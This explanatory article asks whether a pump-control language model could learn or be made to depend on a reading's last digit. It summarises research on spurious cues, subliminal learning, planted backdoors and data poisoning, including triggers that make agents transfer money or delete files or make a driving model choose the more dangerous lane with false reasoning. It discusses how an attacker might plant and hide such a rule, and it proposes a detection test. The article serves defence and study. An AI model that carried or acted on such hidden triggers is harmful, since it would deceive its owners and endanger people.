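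These studies suggest changing a digit in an irrelevant number in the pump example, as well as in the temperature. Anchoring depends on a number's size, so changing a work order's number from 114 to 117 should have almost no effect, while changing it to 914 might have one. A model that reacted as strongly to 117 as to 914 would be responding to something other than size, possibly the last digit.

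## How can a model learn a digit as a cue by accident?

Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit the labels in its training data, so the model can learn a shortcut from a chance pattern in that data. If readings from faulty pumps happen to end in different digits from readings from healthy ones, the model can learn to use the last digit to tell them apart.

### A data set with too many even digits

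Suppose a company trains a model to recognise faulty pumps from their bearing temperatures, using 1,000 readings from faulty pumps and 1,000 from healthy ones. The workshop that handles faults mostly uses a device that shows only even tenths of a degree, so 90% of the faulty readings end in an even digit. The healthy readings come from ordinary thermometers, and 50% of these readings end in an even digit.

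| Last digit | Faulty | Healthy | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 900 | 500 | 64% |
| Odd | 100 | 500 | 17% |

The log-odds of a fault are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of no fault. By Bayes' rule, each type of digit adds the logarithm of its frequency among faulty pumps divided by its frequency among healthy ones:

even: ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59

odd: ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61

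An odd digit is the stronger evidence because it is rare among faulty pumps, while even digits are common in both groups.

The temperature is evidence too. Suppose healthy bearings average 65 °C and faulty ones 75 °C, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 5 °C, and that within each group the last digit is unrelated to how warm the bearing is. The best prediction from a temperature t is then

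log-odds of a fault = 0.4 × (t − 70) + (0.59 if the last digit is even, −1.61 if it is odd).

Changing 71.3 to 71.4 adds 0.04 for the extra warmth and 2.20 for the digit, which raises the probability of a fault from 25% to 76%. Without the digit, it would take about 5.5 °C of warming in the bearing to have the same effect.

This rule gets 86.6% of readings right on the company's own data, compared with 84.1% for a rule that uses only the temperature, so it would also do better in a test on more data from the same sources. But if the workshop replaces its device and half of the faulty readings end in an odd digit, accuracy falls to 80.1%. The model would then miss 42% of the faults with odd last digits and 10% of those with even ones.

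### Where such a pattern could come from

The following origins are illustrations, not documented cases.

- **Rounding habits.** Technicians who inspect a suspect pump may read a dial and round to the nearest half degree, so their readings end in 0 or 5. Healthy pumps might have only automatic readings, with all ten digits.
- **Instrument resolution.** A thermometer with steps of 0.2 °C can produce only even last digits. If it supplies 80% of the faulty readings and ordinary thermometers supply the rest, 90% of the faulty readings will be even, as in the example.
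- **Unit conversion.** Whole degrees Celsius always end in an even digit when software converts them to Fahrenheit with one decimal place. For example, 71 °C becomes 159.8 °F and 72 °C becomes 161.6 °F. Whole degrees Fahrenheit converted to Celsius in the same way never end in 5.
- **Synthetic data.** Real faults are rare, so a company may write one program to simulate them and another to simulate normal operation. If the first program starts at 70.0 °C and raises the temperature in steps of 0.2 °C, all its readings will be even. A language model that invents the readings could add its own preferences, such as the excess of small digits that Shao and colleagues found.

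A pattern that affects both groups equally does no harm. If 90% of the healthy readings were also even, an even digit would add ln(0.9/0.9), which is zero.

### How few examples can be enough

Image classifiers gave an early indication that a shortcut needs very little data. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, took three standard collections of 50,000 or 60,000 training images and added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or faint noise, to a few images of one class. After training, they added the pattern to test images and calculated a *spurious score*, the share of images for which

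p(class, with pattern) − p(class, without pattern) > 0.1.

With the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered training images were enough to raise the score significantly. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

A model is less likely to learn a last digit as a cue in this way. The image pattern appeared only in training images of one class, so no example contradicted the link, whereas every last digit will normally appear in both groups of pumps. Small patterns also tended to have weaker effects than noise spread across the whole image, and a last digit is a small part of a prompt.

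### Feature strength in language-model classifiers

When two features predict the labels equally well, a language model tends to learn one over the other. In one informal set of experiments, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B learnt to separate Spanish code from English prose, which it could do either by language or by the presence of code. On Spanish prose and English code, where the two features disagree, it classified by language.

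The experiments covered 37 features in 663 pairs, and a single number for each feature, its *strength*, predicted most of the results:

d(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Here d is the average log-odds with which the classifier follows feature A over feature B on passages where they disagree, and s is a feature's strength. Strengths work like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. In 92.4% of cases, strengths estimated from the other pairs correctly predicted which feature a fine-tuned model would follow.

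Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. A model trained on data in which all the lies were in Spanish would therefore probably learn to detect Spanish.

None of the 37 features was a last digit. The closest was whether a passage contained many specific numbers, which is little evidence about a single digit. Features visible throughout a passage tended to be strong, which suggests that a last digit would be weaker. But small marks, such as one random string inserted into the text, affected fine-tuned models far more than you would expect from their effect on the activations.

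Examples that contradict the stronger feature can lead a model to learn the weaker one, and in experiments the number of these examples mattered more than their share of the data. In the pump data, 600 of the 2,000 readings contradict the rule that an even last digit means a faulty pump, which should push a model towards using the temperature. The experimental results need some caution, because an AI system carried out most of the experiments and nobody reviewed its code in detail.

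### Accidental cues in post-training data

*Post-training* turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Developers assemble the post-training data from many collections, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models also learn accidental differences between these collections, much as a pump model could learn the difference between two thermometers.

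Researchers traced several accidentally learned cues in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of these uses come from one collection of coding problems. The trained model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody asked for.

Another cue was LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. It appears in 23% of the prompts in one mathematics collection but in only 0.07% of prompts in the other collections. In the mathematics collection, 65% of the answers use a Python algebra library, which Tülu 3 cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to test questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it often made up incorrect results.

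A few hundred examples can be enough to teach a model an accidental cue. About 250 of Tülu 3's 940,000 training examples correct a false claim about an invention, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learnt to reject true claims in the same format. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues tested the cause by training new versions with fewer of these corrections or with added examples of true claims. Both changes made the model reject fewer true claims.

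The evidence closest to a digit cue comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model. It often answered that correct sums were wrong, and its answer could depend on how a number was written. The table shows how often it answered "No" in 20 attempts at each question.

| Question | "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2.0+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5.0=7? | 5% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |

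Writing 5 as 5.0 doesn't change its value, so the model responded to a numeric surface feature. But writing 2 as 2.0 made no difference, and adding brackets worked even better than 5.0, so the model did not respond to decimals in general. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wording or format. The numbers mattered too, since Haiku rejected most small sums but tended to accept those where the numbers were equal or one was twice the other. The cause is unknown, because the researchers could trace behaviour to training data only for Tülu 3.

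Larger models do not seem to avoid the problem. The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learnt the three accidental cues that the researchers compared across sizes, although the smallest learnt them most consistently. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, strengthened some cues and weakened others but generally did not remove them.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) found less consistent harm. It compared three post-training methods on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents. Raising the degree of spurious correlation from 10% to 90% often, but not always, made the models worse, and no method was best in every case.

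### Subliminal learning from number sequences

Numbers in training data can also change a model's behaviour without becoming a cue. *Subliminal learning*, which researchers first reported in 2025, is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

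1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love a certain animal, such as cats.
2. It continues lists of random three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything other than three-digit numbers and separators.
4. A "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the instruction.
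5. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The filter removes every mention of the animal, but the student model can still learn the preference. Wolves appeared in 8.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the share rose to as much as 50.4% with the default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. It reached 97.9% when the prompt introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing. When the training and test prompts differed, the share never exceeded 20%.

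The effect is also unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on (a LoRA adapter). Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer with full training, but in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

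Transfer is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Tang and colleagues compared students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many runs produced a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase in the animal's probability in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
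|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base is therefore not strictly necessary, but most of the effect depends on it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift, which also changes its answers about animals. In a different model, the same direction would have different effects. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost all of the transfer disappeared.

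Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a similar result for a simple image classifier. If teacher and student start from the same weights and each takes one small training step, the student's outputs on the teacher's task change by approximately

Δz ≈ c × M Mᵀ × (−g),

where c is a positive constant, g is the gradient of the teacher's loss (the direction in which its error grows fastest), and M is a matrix that depends on the shared weights. Because gᵀM Mᵀg equals the squared length of Mᵀg, it cannot be negative. To a first approximation, imitating the teacher's unrelated outputs therefore cannot make the student worse at the teacher's task. With different starting weights, M Mᵀ becomes a product of two different matrices, and this guarantee is lost.

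How often each number appears can carry part of the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the training lists with random draws that matched only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in three Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers may matter more in those models.

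Subliminal learning concerns digits in the training data, not digits in the prompt. The student model prefers wolves whether or not the question contains a number. If a similar process made a pump model favour "continue", it would shift the margin for every reading, not just those that end in 7, so a digit-swap test would not detect it.

### When would a digit outweigh the temperature?

Which features a model uses depends on how well each one predicts the label and how easily the model can learn it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties *predictivity* and *availability*. They define predictivity as the probability that a feature alone gives the right label. In the pump data, the last digit has a predictivity of 0.70, because the rule "even means faulty" is right for 1,400 of the 2,000 readings. The temperature has a predictivity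 of 0.84.

Hermann and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data with two features. The main feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut had 0.85 but was 64 times as large in the input. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more. Networks that could only compute weighted sums showed little of this bias. An image classifier also favoured the colour of a large circle over that of a small square, even when the square's colour was more predictive. None of these was a language model, and the last digit of a pump reading is less predictive than the temperature by more than the 0.05 that separated the two synthetic features.

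Comparing a model with the best possible classifier, as Hermann and colleagues do, separates useful reliance on a digit from bias toward it. In the even-digit data, the best classifier treats a change from 71.3 to 71.4 like 5.5 °C of warming, because the digit adds information to the temperature. Between about 68.5 and 74.0 °C, where 26% of the readings lie, the digit alone determines the classifier's output. A model could learn this even if it read every temperature perfectly, and more data from the same devices would show the same pattern. The model would show the bias that Hermann and colleagues measured only if it gave the digit more weight than the best classifier does.

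If the labels instead follow a fixed limit, such as "shut down" at 80.0 °C or above, the temperature predicts them perfectly and the digit adds no information. A model would then rely on the digit only if it were easier to use than the temperature. That seems unlikely for a reading of 65 °C with a limit in the same unit. It is more plausible when the reading is close to the limit or the limit is in another unit, because models often compare such quantities poorly, as Sasaki and colleagues found. The last digit of a reading with one decimal place is a separate token that the model doesn't have to compare with anything.

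Stating the limit in the training prompts should also help, because in the feature-strength experiments, naming the intended feature usually made fine-tuned models rely on it more. A model is therefore most likely to learn a digit cue if its prompts state no limit, its labels come from uncertain diagnoses, and most of the readings for one label come from a single device or program.

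## Can dependence on a digit be planted on purpose?

In the even-digit data, the digit became a cue because faulty pumps happened to have a different thermometer. Someone who can influence a model's training could create such a link deliberately and choose both the digit and the action. No published study appears to have planted a rule in a language model based on the last digit of a reading, but researchers have planted rules based on sensor values, common numbers in tables, and phrases in prompts that contain measurements.

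### Who could plant a rule, and at which stage

Different people have access to each stage of a model's training. In *pretraining*, a model learns from a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web, where almost anybody can publish. For *fine-tuning*, companies often get examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could become one, although researchers have studied this route less. A company may also outsource the training or download a model that somebody else has fine-tuned. The publisher of a downloaded model controls all of its fine-tuning data, while the user sees only the finished model.

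A rule can be planted in a model as early as pretraining. Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, contains harmless backdoors that its developers included on purpose. In the eight-billion-parameter version, a nine-token Latin phrase planted during pretraining makes the model switch from English to French, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 99% for Gaperon's triggers.

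Attackers usually want a trigger that seldom appears by accident. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) requires this, and chooses the word "dormant" after checking how often candidate words occur in three collections of conversations. But a rare trigger can look odd. "Quartz ledger:", the phrase in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, would stand out in a pump's log, while "Bearing temperature 71.7 °C" would not, because the prompt is supposed to contain readings.

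*Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, separates explicit triggers, such as characters or sentences, from implicit ones, such as a writing style or a grammatical structure. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered across a conversation. A last digit is a character, so it would count as explicit, but a reader would be no more likely to notice it than to notice a slightly formal style.

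### A driving controller with a hidden rule

In the earliest close example, *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in a neural network that controlled an automated car. A single car with such a controller can smooth out the waves of braking that can grow from small differences in speed when many people drive around a ring road. The network received the speeds and positions of the vehicles and chose how the car should accelerate or change lanes. The researchers ran their tests in a traffic simulator, on circuits with one and two lanes.

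The triggers were particular combinations of speeds and positions. In an "insurance attack", the trigger made the automated car accelerate into the vehicle in front. In a "congestion attack", it made the car speed up and slow down in a way that brought back the waves of braking. An attacker driving one of the surrounding cars could partly create these combinations on the road.

Wang and colleagues chose combinations that were physically possible and close to genuine traffic data, so that the added training examples would be hard to spot. When no trigger was present, the altered controller lost at most 1% of its cumulative reward, the total score it earned for keeping traffic smooth. An owner who tested it only in ordinary traffic would therefore see almost no difference.

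This resembles the pump example in that the trigger consists of plausible sensor values and the action is dangerous. But the controller received speeds as quantities, not as text. Speeds of 7.13 and 7.14 metres per second are almost the same input to such a network, so a planted rule would tend to cover a small range of speeds. The proof by Fu and colleagues suggests that a last digit is hard to extract from a number stored as a point on a line. A language model, however, often receives the last digit as a separate token.

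An attacker would also have less control over a last digit than over the distance between two cars. If the thermometer's noise is half a degree, nobody can make the next reading end in 7 by warming the bearing. The attacker would have to alter the log or wait for a 7 to appear by chance, as it would in about a tenth of readings.

### Common values in tables of data

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, tested whether ordinary numbers can work as triggers. Their main targets were three neural networks that make predictions from rows of a table. The four data sets covered loans, types of forest, particle physics and astronomy. They assumed an attacker who could alter some training rows but knew nothing about the model's design. For example, a loan applicant could then change a few entries in a form to make the model predict repayment.

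A value outside a column's normal range makes an effective trigger, but anyone checking for outliers can find it. The researchers therefore also tried values inside the range, using three columns at once. When they used each column's minimum, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time with at most 0.4% of the data poisoned, except for one model on the astronomy data. The median and the most common value worked about as well in most cases, with at most 3% of the data poisoned. The mean worked worst. Accuracy on ordinary rows hardly changed.

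Using the most common value for each of the three entries hides the trigger well because each entry looks normal. The combination was still rare, and the researchers checked that no unmodified row contained it. If three values each appear independently in a tenth of rows, all three appear together in only one row in a thousand. A single last digit would be far more common than the triggers in this study.

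Some of the attacks left every label correct, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time in most experiments. A person checking the labels one by one would have found nothing wrong. Checking labels would also have missed the accidental pattern in the even-digit data, where every pump labeled faulty really was faulty.

The results also suggest that a last digit might be a poor trigger. Columns with evenly spread values tended to make less effective triggers than columns with tightly clustered values, and last digits are usually spread very evenly. This evidence is weak because it comes from tests with out-of-range values, which a last digit can't have. These models, too, received numbers as quantities, and each trigger was a fixed set of values. A digit rule would have to treat 61.7, 66.7 and 71.7 alike and ignore the values between them.

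### Driving prompts with numbers and a phrase

*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of attacks, called BALD, on language models that make decisions for cars and household robots. In one task, the prompt describes a two-lane highway and gives the time to collision in each lane, in seconds. The model has to choose the lane with the longer time.

In the paper's example, the time to collision is 1.2 seconds in the left lane and 4.2 seconds in the right, so the right lane is correct. The prompt also contains the trigger phrase "in Arcane parlance". The altered model chooses the left lane, and its written reasoning includes the false statement that the left lane has the longer time. The table shows the results on this task.

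| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy with the backdoor, phrase absent | Attack success, phrase present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68.8% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| PaLM2 | 61.3% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 100.0% |

The attack could spread through downloads of fine-tuned models. Models score low on driving before fine-tuning, so a user who needs a driving model has a good reason to download a fine-tuned one, and the version with the backdoor is about as good as a clean one on ordinary prompts. Poisoning 7.5% of the fine-tuning data made the attack succeed nearly 100% of the time on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2.

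BALD closely resembles the pump example except for its trigger. The model reads measurements as text, has to compare them, and makes a decision that affects safety. The planted rule overrides a comparison that the same model otherwise gets right almost every time. But a phrase triggers the rule, so changing 4.2 to 4.3 would not activate it.

Jiao and colleagues also planted a trigger made of ordinary content. The model was supposed to accelerate when a description mentioned a grey rubbish bin in front of the car. This trigger worked less reliably than the phrase, with success rates of 78% for GPT-3.5, 86% for LLaMA2 and 36% for PaLM2, although the abstract gives rates above 65% for such scenario triggers.

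However, the bin was much harder to filter out. The researchers tried a defence that removes the most unusual words from each prompt before the model reads it. The results below are for GPT-3.5 on descriptions of street scenes.

| Words removed | Phrase: attack success | Phrase: accuracy | Bin: attack success | Bin: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74% | 78% | 64% |
| 1 | 100% | 74% | 78% | 64% |
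| 5 | 80% | 74% | 80% | 64% |
| 10 | 24% | 64% | 76% | 60% |

Removing ten words stopped most of the attacks that relied on the phrase, but it reduced accuracy somewhat and made responses take about eight times as long. It had almost no effect on attacks that relied on the bin, because the bin was described in ordinary words. A temperature of 71.7 °C would probably pass such a filter too. A stricter filter that removed readings would also remove the information the model needs to decide.

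The bin experiments also show that it can be hard to make a rule precise. The researchers tested scenes that resembled the trigger without matching it, and a simple version of the attack on GPT-3.5 misfired on 96% of them. After the researchers added contrasting examples to the training data, this fell to 12%, but the success rate on true matches also fell, from 94% to 78%. For a rule about the digit 7, the similar cases would be readings that end in 6 or 8. Digits should be easier to tell apart than street scenes, since each digit has its own token in a reading with one decimal.

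All of these percentages come from small tests, and the street-scene data had only 50 scenes for measuring ordinary accuracy. The attacker's task also differs between the triggers. Using the phrase requires access to the prompt while the system is running, or to a database from which the system retrieves text. Using the bin requires somebody to put one in the road, whereas a digit would require neither that nor the access needed for the phrase.

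### A range of IP addresses

The closest published example of a language model triggered by a digit is one triggered by a group of IP addresses. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B as an *agent*, a model that can act through software tools. The agent's instructions included the user's name, location and IP address. If the address was in the group 172.29.0.0/16, the agent carried out a harmful action, such as transferring money, changing a password or deleting files.

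The trigger is any IP address whose first two numbers are 172 and 29. The last two can vary, which gives 65,536 addresses. The researchers combined this trigger and several others, including cities and languages, with seven harmful actions. They report success rates of about 100% and no harmful actions when the trigger was absent.

The trigger is numerical, and an address is ordinary in such a prompt. But every address in the group begins with "172.29" and no address outside it does, so it is unclear whether the model learnt a range of numbers or a piece of text. A range whose addresses share no distinguishing text could separate the two explanations. For example, the addresses from 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255 form a single group, but they share no text that distinguishes them from addresses beginning with 172.15 or 172.32.

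The backdoor still differs from the pump case in several ways. The trigger has five digits at the start of a string, instead of one at the end. An IP address is only a label, so the agent had no legitimate reason to base its action on the number, whereas the pump model must use the temperature and would have to learn the digit rule alongside it. To measure recognition separately from the action, the researchers also trained the model to write "Trigger subnet detected!" in its reasoning before it acted, so the backdoor was not secret in practice.

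### Written digits and computed values

A planted rule can depend on the characters in a prompt or on a value that the model has to work out. The table compares two possible rules for the pump. One applies when the written reading ends in 7, and the other when the temperature is between 71 and 72 °C.

| Reading | Written with a final 7? | Between 71 and 72 °C? |
|---|---|---|
| 71.7 °C | Yes | Yes |
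| 71.70 °C | No | Yes |
| 71.3 °C | No | Yes |
| 61.7 °C | Yes | No |
| 344.85 K | No | Yes |

Adding a zero or changing the unit disables the rule about the written digit. The rule about value still works after either change, if the model converts kelvins to degrees Celsius correctly. The triggers in the traffic and table studies also depend on value, because their models received no written digits as input.

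A model can also react to a number that appears nowhere in its prompt. A public model card, which nobody appears to have reviewed independently, describes a modified version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When a teacher asks it to confirm that a student has attempted a maths problem, the model replies in the voice of a comic-book villain if the correct answer is 53, and normally otherwise. One problem asks for the total cost of 7 metres of pipe at $5 per metre and 6 metres at $3 per metre. The answer is 53, but the question doesn't contain that number.

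According to the card, the villain appeared in 97% to 99% of replies when the true answer was 53 and in at most 2% when it was not, over five rounds of 200 problems. Some of the students' answers were wrong, so a model that only looked for "53" in the student's work would fail on those problems, but the difference between the two rates was still about 96 percentage points. The new problems came from the same sources as the training problems, so it is unclear how well the rule would hold on problems from other sources.

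This behaviour depends on written reasoning. An earlier version had a difference of 99 percentage points with reasoning and 8 without it. The behaviour is easy to discover because the reasoning includes whether the answer is 53 in about 98% of cases. According to the card, training the model to do this without a hint took several stages, and simply removing the hint did not work.

A rule about a written last digit would need no such calculation. The probing results described earlier suggest that the digit is already available in the model's activations, so the rule could probably work in a model that answers "continue" or "shut down" immediately, with no reasoning for the owner to inspect. This is an inference from the two kinds of trigger, which nobody seems to have compared in one model.

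### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage, which would make large models harder to attack because they train on more text.

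The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and the others received half or twice that amount. Into the training text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger followed by random tokens. An attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

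The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens the largest model trained on. The share was about 20 times as high for the smallest model, at 0.0035%, yet the attack was about equally effective on both.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The model still refused when the prompt contained a similar-looking trigger, which suggests that a planted rule can be quite exact.

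These findings come from models with at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. The planted behaviours were simple, and more complex ones may need more data. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. Anthropic, which took part in the research, considers the gibberish backdoor a narrow, low-risk vulnerability, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

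For a digit trigger, there is a further reason for doubt. A constant number of documents can be enough when the trigger is almost absent from the clean data, so that nothing contradicts the planted rule. A last digit appears throughout the clean data. Suppose the poisoned examples teach the pump model to answer "continue" when a reading is above the limit and ends in 7. The correct examples above the limit teach it to answer "shut down", and about a tenth of them also end in 7. Among all the examples that contain the trigger, the share that teach "continue" is

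share = P / (P + qC),

where P is the number of poisoned examples, C the number of correct examples above the limit, and q the fraction of those that contain the trigger. The table gives this share for 250 poisoned examples.

| Correct examples above the limit | Rare phrase (q = 0) | Last digit 7 (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 2.4% |

Extra clean data does not affect the phrase, but it steadily weakens the digit rule. With 10,000 correct examples, a model that reproduced these shares would still answer "shut down" at 80.7 °C, but by a margin of only about 1.4 nats. The poisoned examples would have made it less certain without changing its answer.

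An attacker who contributes a few documents to a huge collection is therefore unlikely to plant a digit rule. The publisher of a fine-tuned model doesn't have this problem, because the publisher chooses all the fine-tuning examples and can leave out any that contradict the rule. If a pump model ever has such a rule, the most likely source is whoever controlled its fine-tuning.

### Does later training remove the rule?

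A company that downloads a model may fine-tune it again on its own data. In one BALD test, this reduced the phrase's success rate from 100% to 58%. When Jiao and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on prompts that paired the phrase with correct answers, the rate fell to zero. Accuracy stayed at 100% in both cases. To use the more effective method, the company normally has to know the trigger.

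Huang and colleagues tested a way around this. They planted a second backdoor, then trained the model to stop obeying it, hoping the unknown one would disappear too. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments, and the further training removed it in nearly all of the rest. In one model they examined internally, some signs of the original trigger remained in the activations even though the harmful behaviour had gone. All of this work used a single model, so it may not carry over to others.

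A digit rule might be easier to remove than one triggered by a phrase, because a company's own readings would include the trigger even if nobody knew what it was. About a tenth of them would end in 7, and their correct labels would serve the same purpose as the correct answers in the BALD test. But the right answer for a healthy pump is "continue" whatever the last digit. Only readings at or above the limit would contradict a rule to answer "continue" after a 7, and a well-run plant has few of them.

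## How can dependence on a digit be detected?

A plant's ordinary readings may not remove or reveal a digit rule that someone has inserted in a model. But a tester can write prompts that combine any temperature with any last digit, and doesn't need to know whether someone inserted the rule or the model learnt it by accident. A tester with access to the model's files can also look for traces of the rule in the activations and weights.

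### A digit-swap test for the pump

The digit-swap test below is a proposal, and its numbers are hypothetical. As before, the limit is 80.0 °C and the model answers "continue" or "shut down".

1. Choose temperatures well away from the limit on both sides, such as the ten whole degrees from 65 to 74 and the ten from 87 to 96.
2. Combine each whole degree with all ten last digits, so that 65 becomes 65.0, 65.1 and so on up to 65.9. This gives 200 readings.
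3. Put each reading into four differently worded prompts, for a total of 800.
4. Run each prompt several times to see how much the output varies when nothing changes.
5. Record the margin as well as the decision.
6. On each side of the limit, fit the results to the temperature and the last digit.

Both sides matter because a planted rule might act only on hot bearings. On each side, the earlier formula for m, the margin for "continue", simplifies to

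m = a + b × v + g(d) + e,

where v is the temperature and e the variation left over. The constant a can differ between wordings. The term g(d) is a separate number for each last digit, and the ten numbers add up to zero. A logistic regression applies the same formula to decisions, with the log-odds of "continue" in place of the margin.

The readings need to span several whole degrees. If they all lay between 71.0 and 71.9, a higher last digit would always mean a warmer bearing, and the fit could not separate the effect of the digit from the effect of temperature. With ten whole degrees, comparing 65.7 with 74.7 shows the effect of temperature while the last digit stays the same.

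The pattern of g(d) helps to identify the cause. The table assumes that each extra degree lowers the margin by half a nat.

| What the model does | Effect on the margin for "continue" |
|---|---|
| Favours "continue" by one nat after a 7 | +0.9 for 7 and −0.1 for every other digit |
| Uses the cue in the even-digit data | −1.1 for even digits and +1.1 for odd ones |
| Ignores tenths of a degree | A steady rise from −0.23 for 0 to +0.23 for 9 |
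| Gives unstable answers | No consistent pattern, but a lot of leftover variation |

A model that ignores tenths treats 71.9 as 71, so it continues slightly too often. This would show up as a digit effect in the fit, even though it is only a loss of precision.

### How small an effect could the test find?

Suppose the leftover variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. Each digit appears in 40 prompts on each side of the limit, and the other nine digits appear in 360. If all the prompts vary independently, the standard error of the difference between one digit and the rest is

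0.5 × √(1/40 + 1/360) = 0.083 nats.

An effect of one nat would then be 12 standard errors, which is easy to detect. But the four wordings of a reading may not be independent. In the worst case, they add no information beyond a single wording, so the standard error doubles to 0.167 and the same effect is six standard errors.

Decisions are far less informative at these temperatures. In the earlier example, a final 7 raised the margin at 71.7 °C from 8 to 9, which lowers the probability of "shut down" from 0.034% to 0.012%. Detecting that difference from sampled answers, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, would take roughly 80,000 runs with a 7 and another 80,000 without. A tester without access to log-probabilities would do better to use readings nearer the limit, where the model is less certain.

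A model's answer may change with the last digit because the temperature has crossed a limit, but that would change the answer only once as the temperature rises. If the model reliably answers "shut down" at 80.6 °C, "continue" at 80.7 °C and "shut down" at 80.8 °C, the limit cannot explain both changes.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Testing ten digits on two sides of the limit requires 20 comparisons. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if the comparisons were independent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so a digit's effect would count as significant only if its p-value were below 0.0025. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent.

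The stricter level makes small effects harder to find. With the standard errors above, the smallest effect that the test would have an 80% chance of detecting is between 0.32 and 0.64 nats, depending on how much the extra wordings help. A rule about odd and even digits is easier to detect with a single comparison between the two groups than with ten separate comparisons.

The largest of 20 estimates is also likely to be an overestimate, because chance helped to make it the largest. The tester should therefore measure that digit's effect again on new readings. For example, if 7 stands out between 65 and 74 °C, the next batch could use temperatures from 55 to 64 °C.

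### How many random tests would meet the trigger?

An owner who tests a model on randomly chosen readings may never happen to include the trigger. If a share p of the readings contains it, the probability that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, that probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Trigger | Share of readings | Random tests needed |
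|---|---|---|
| One particular last digit | 1 in 10 | 29 |
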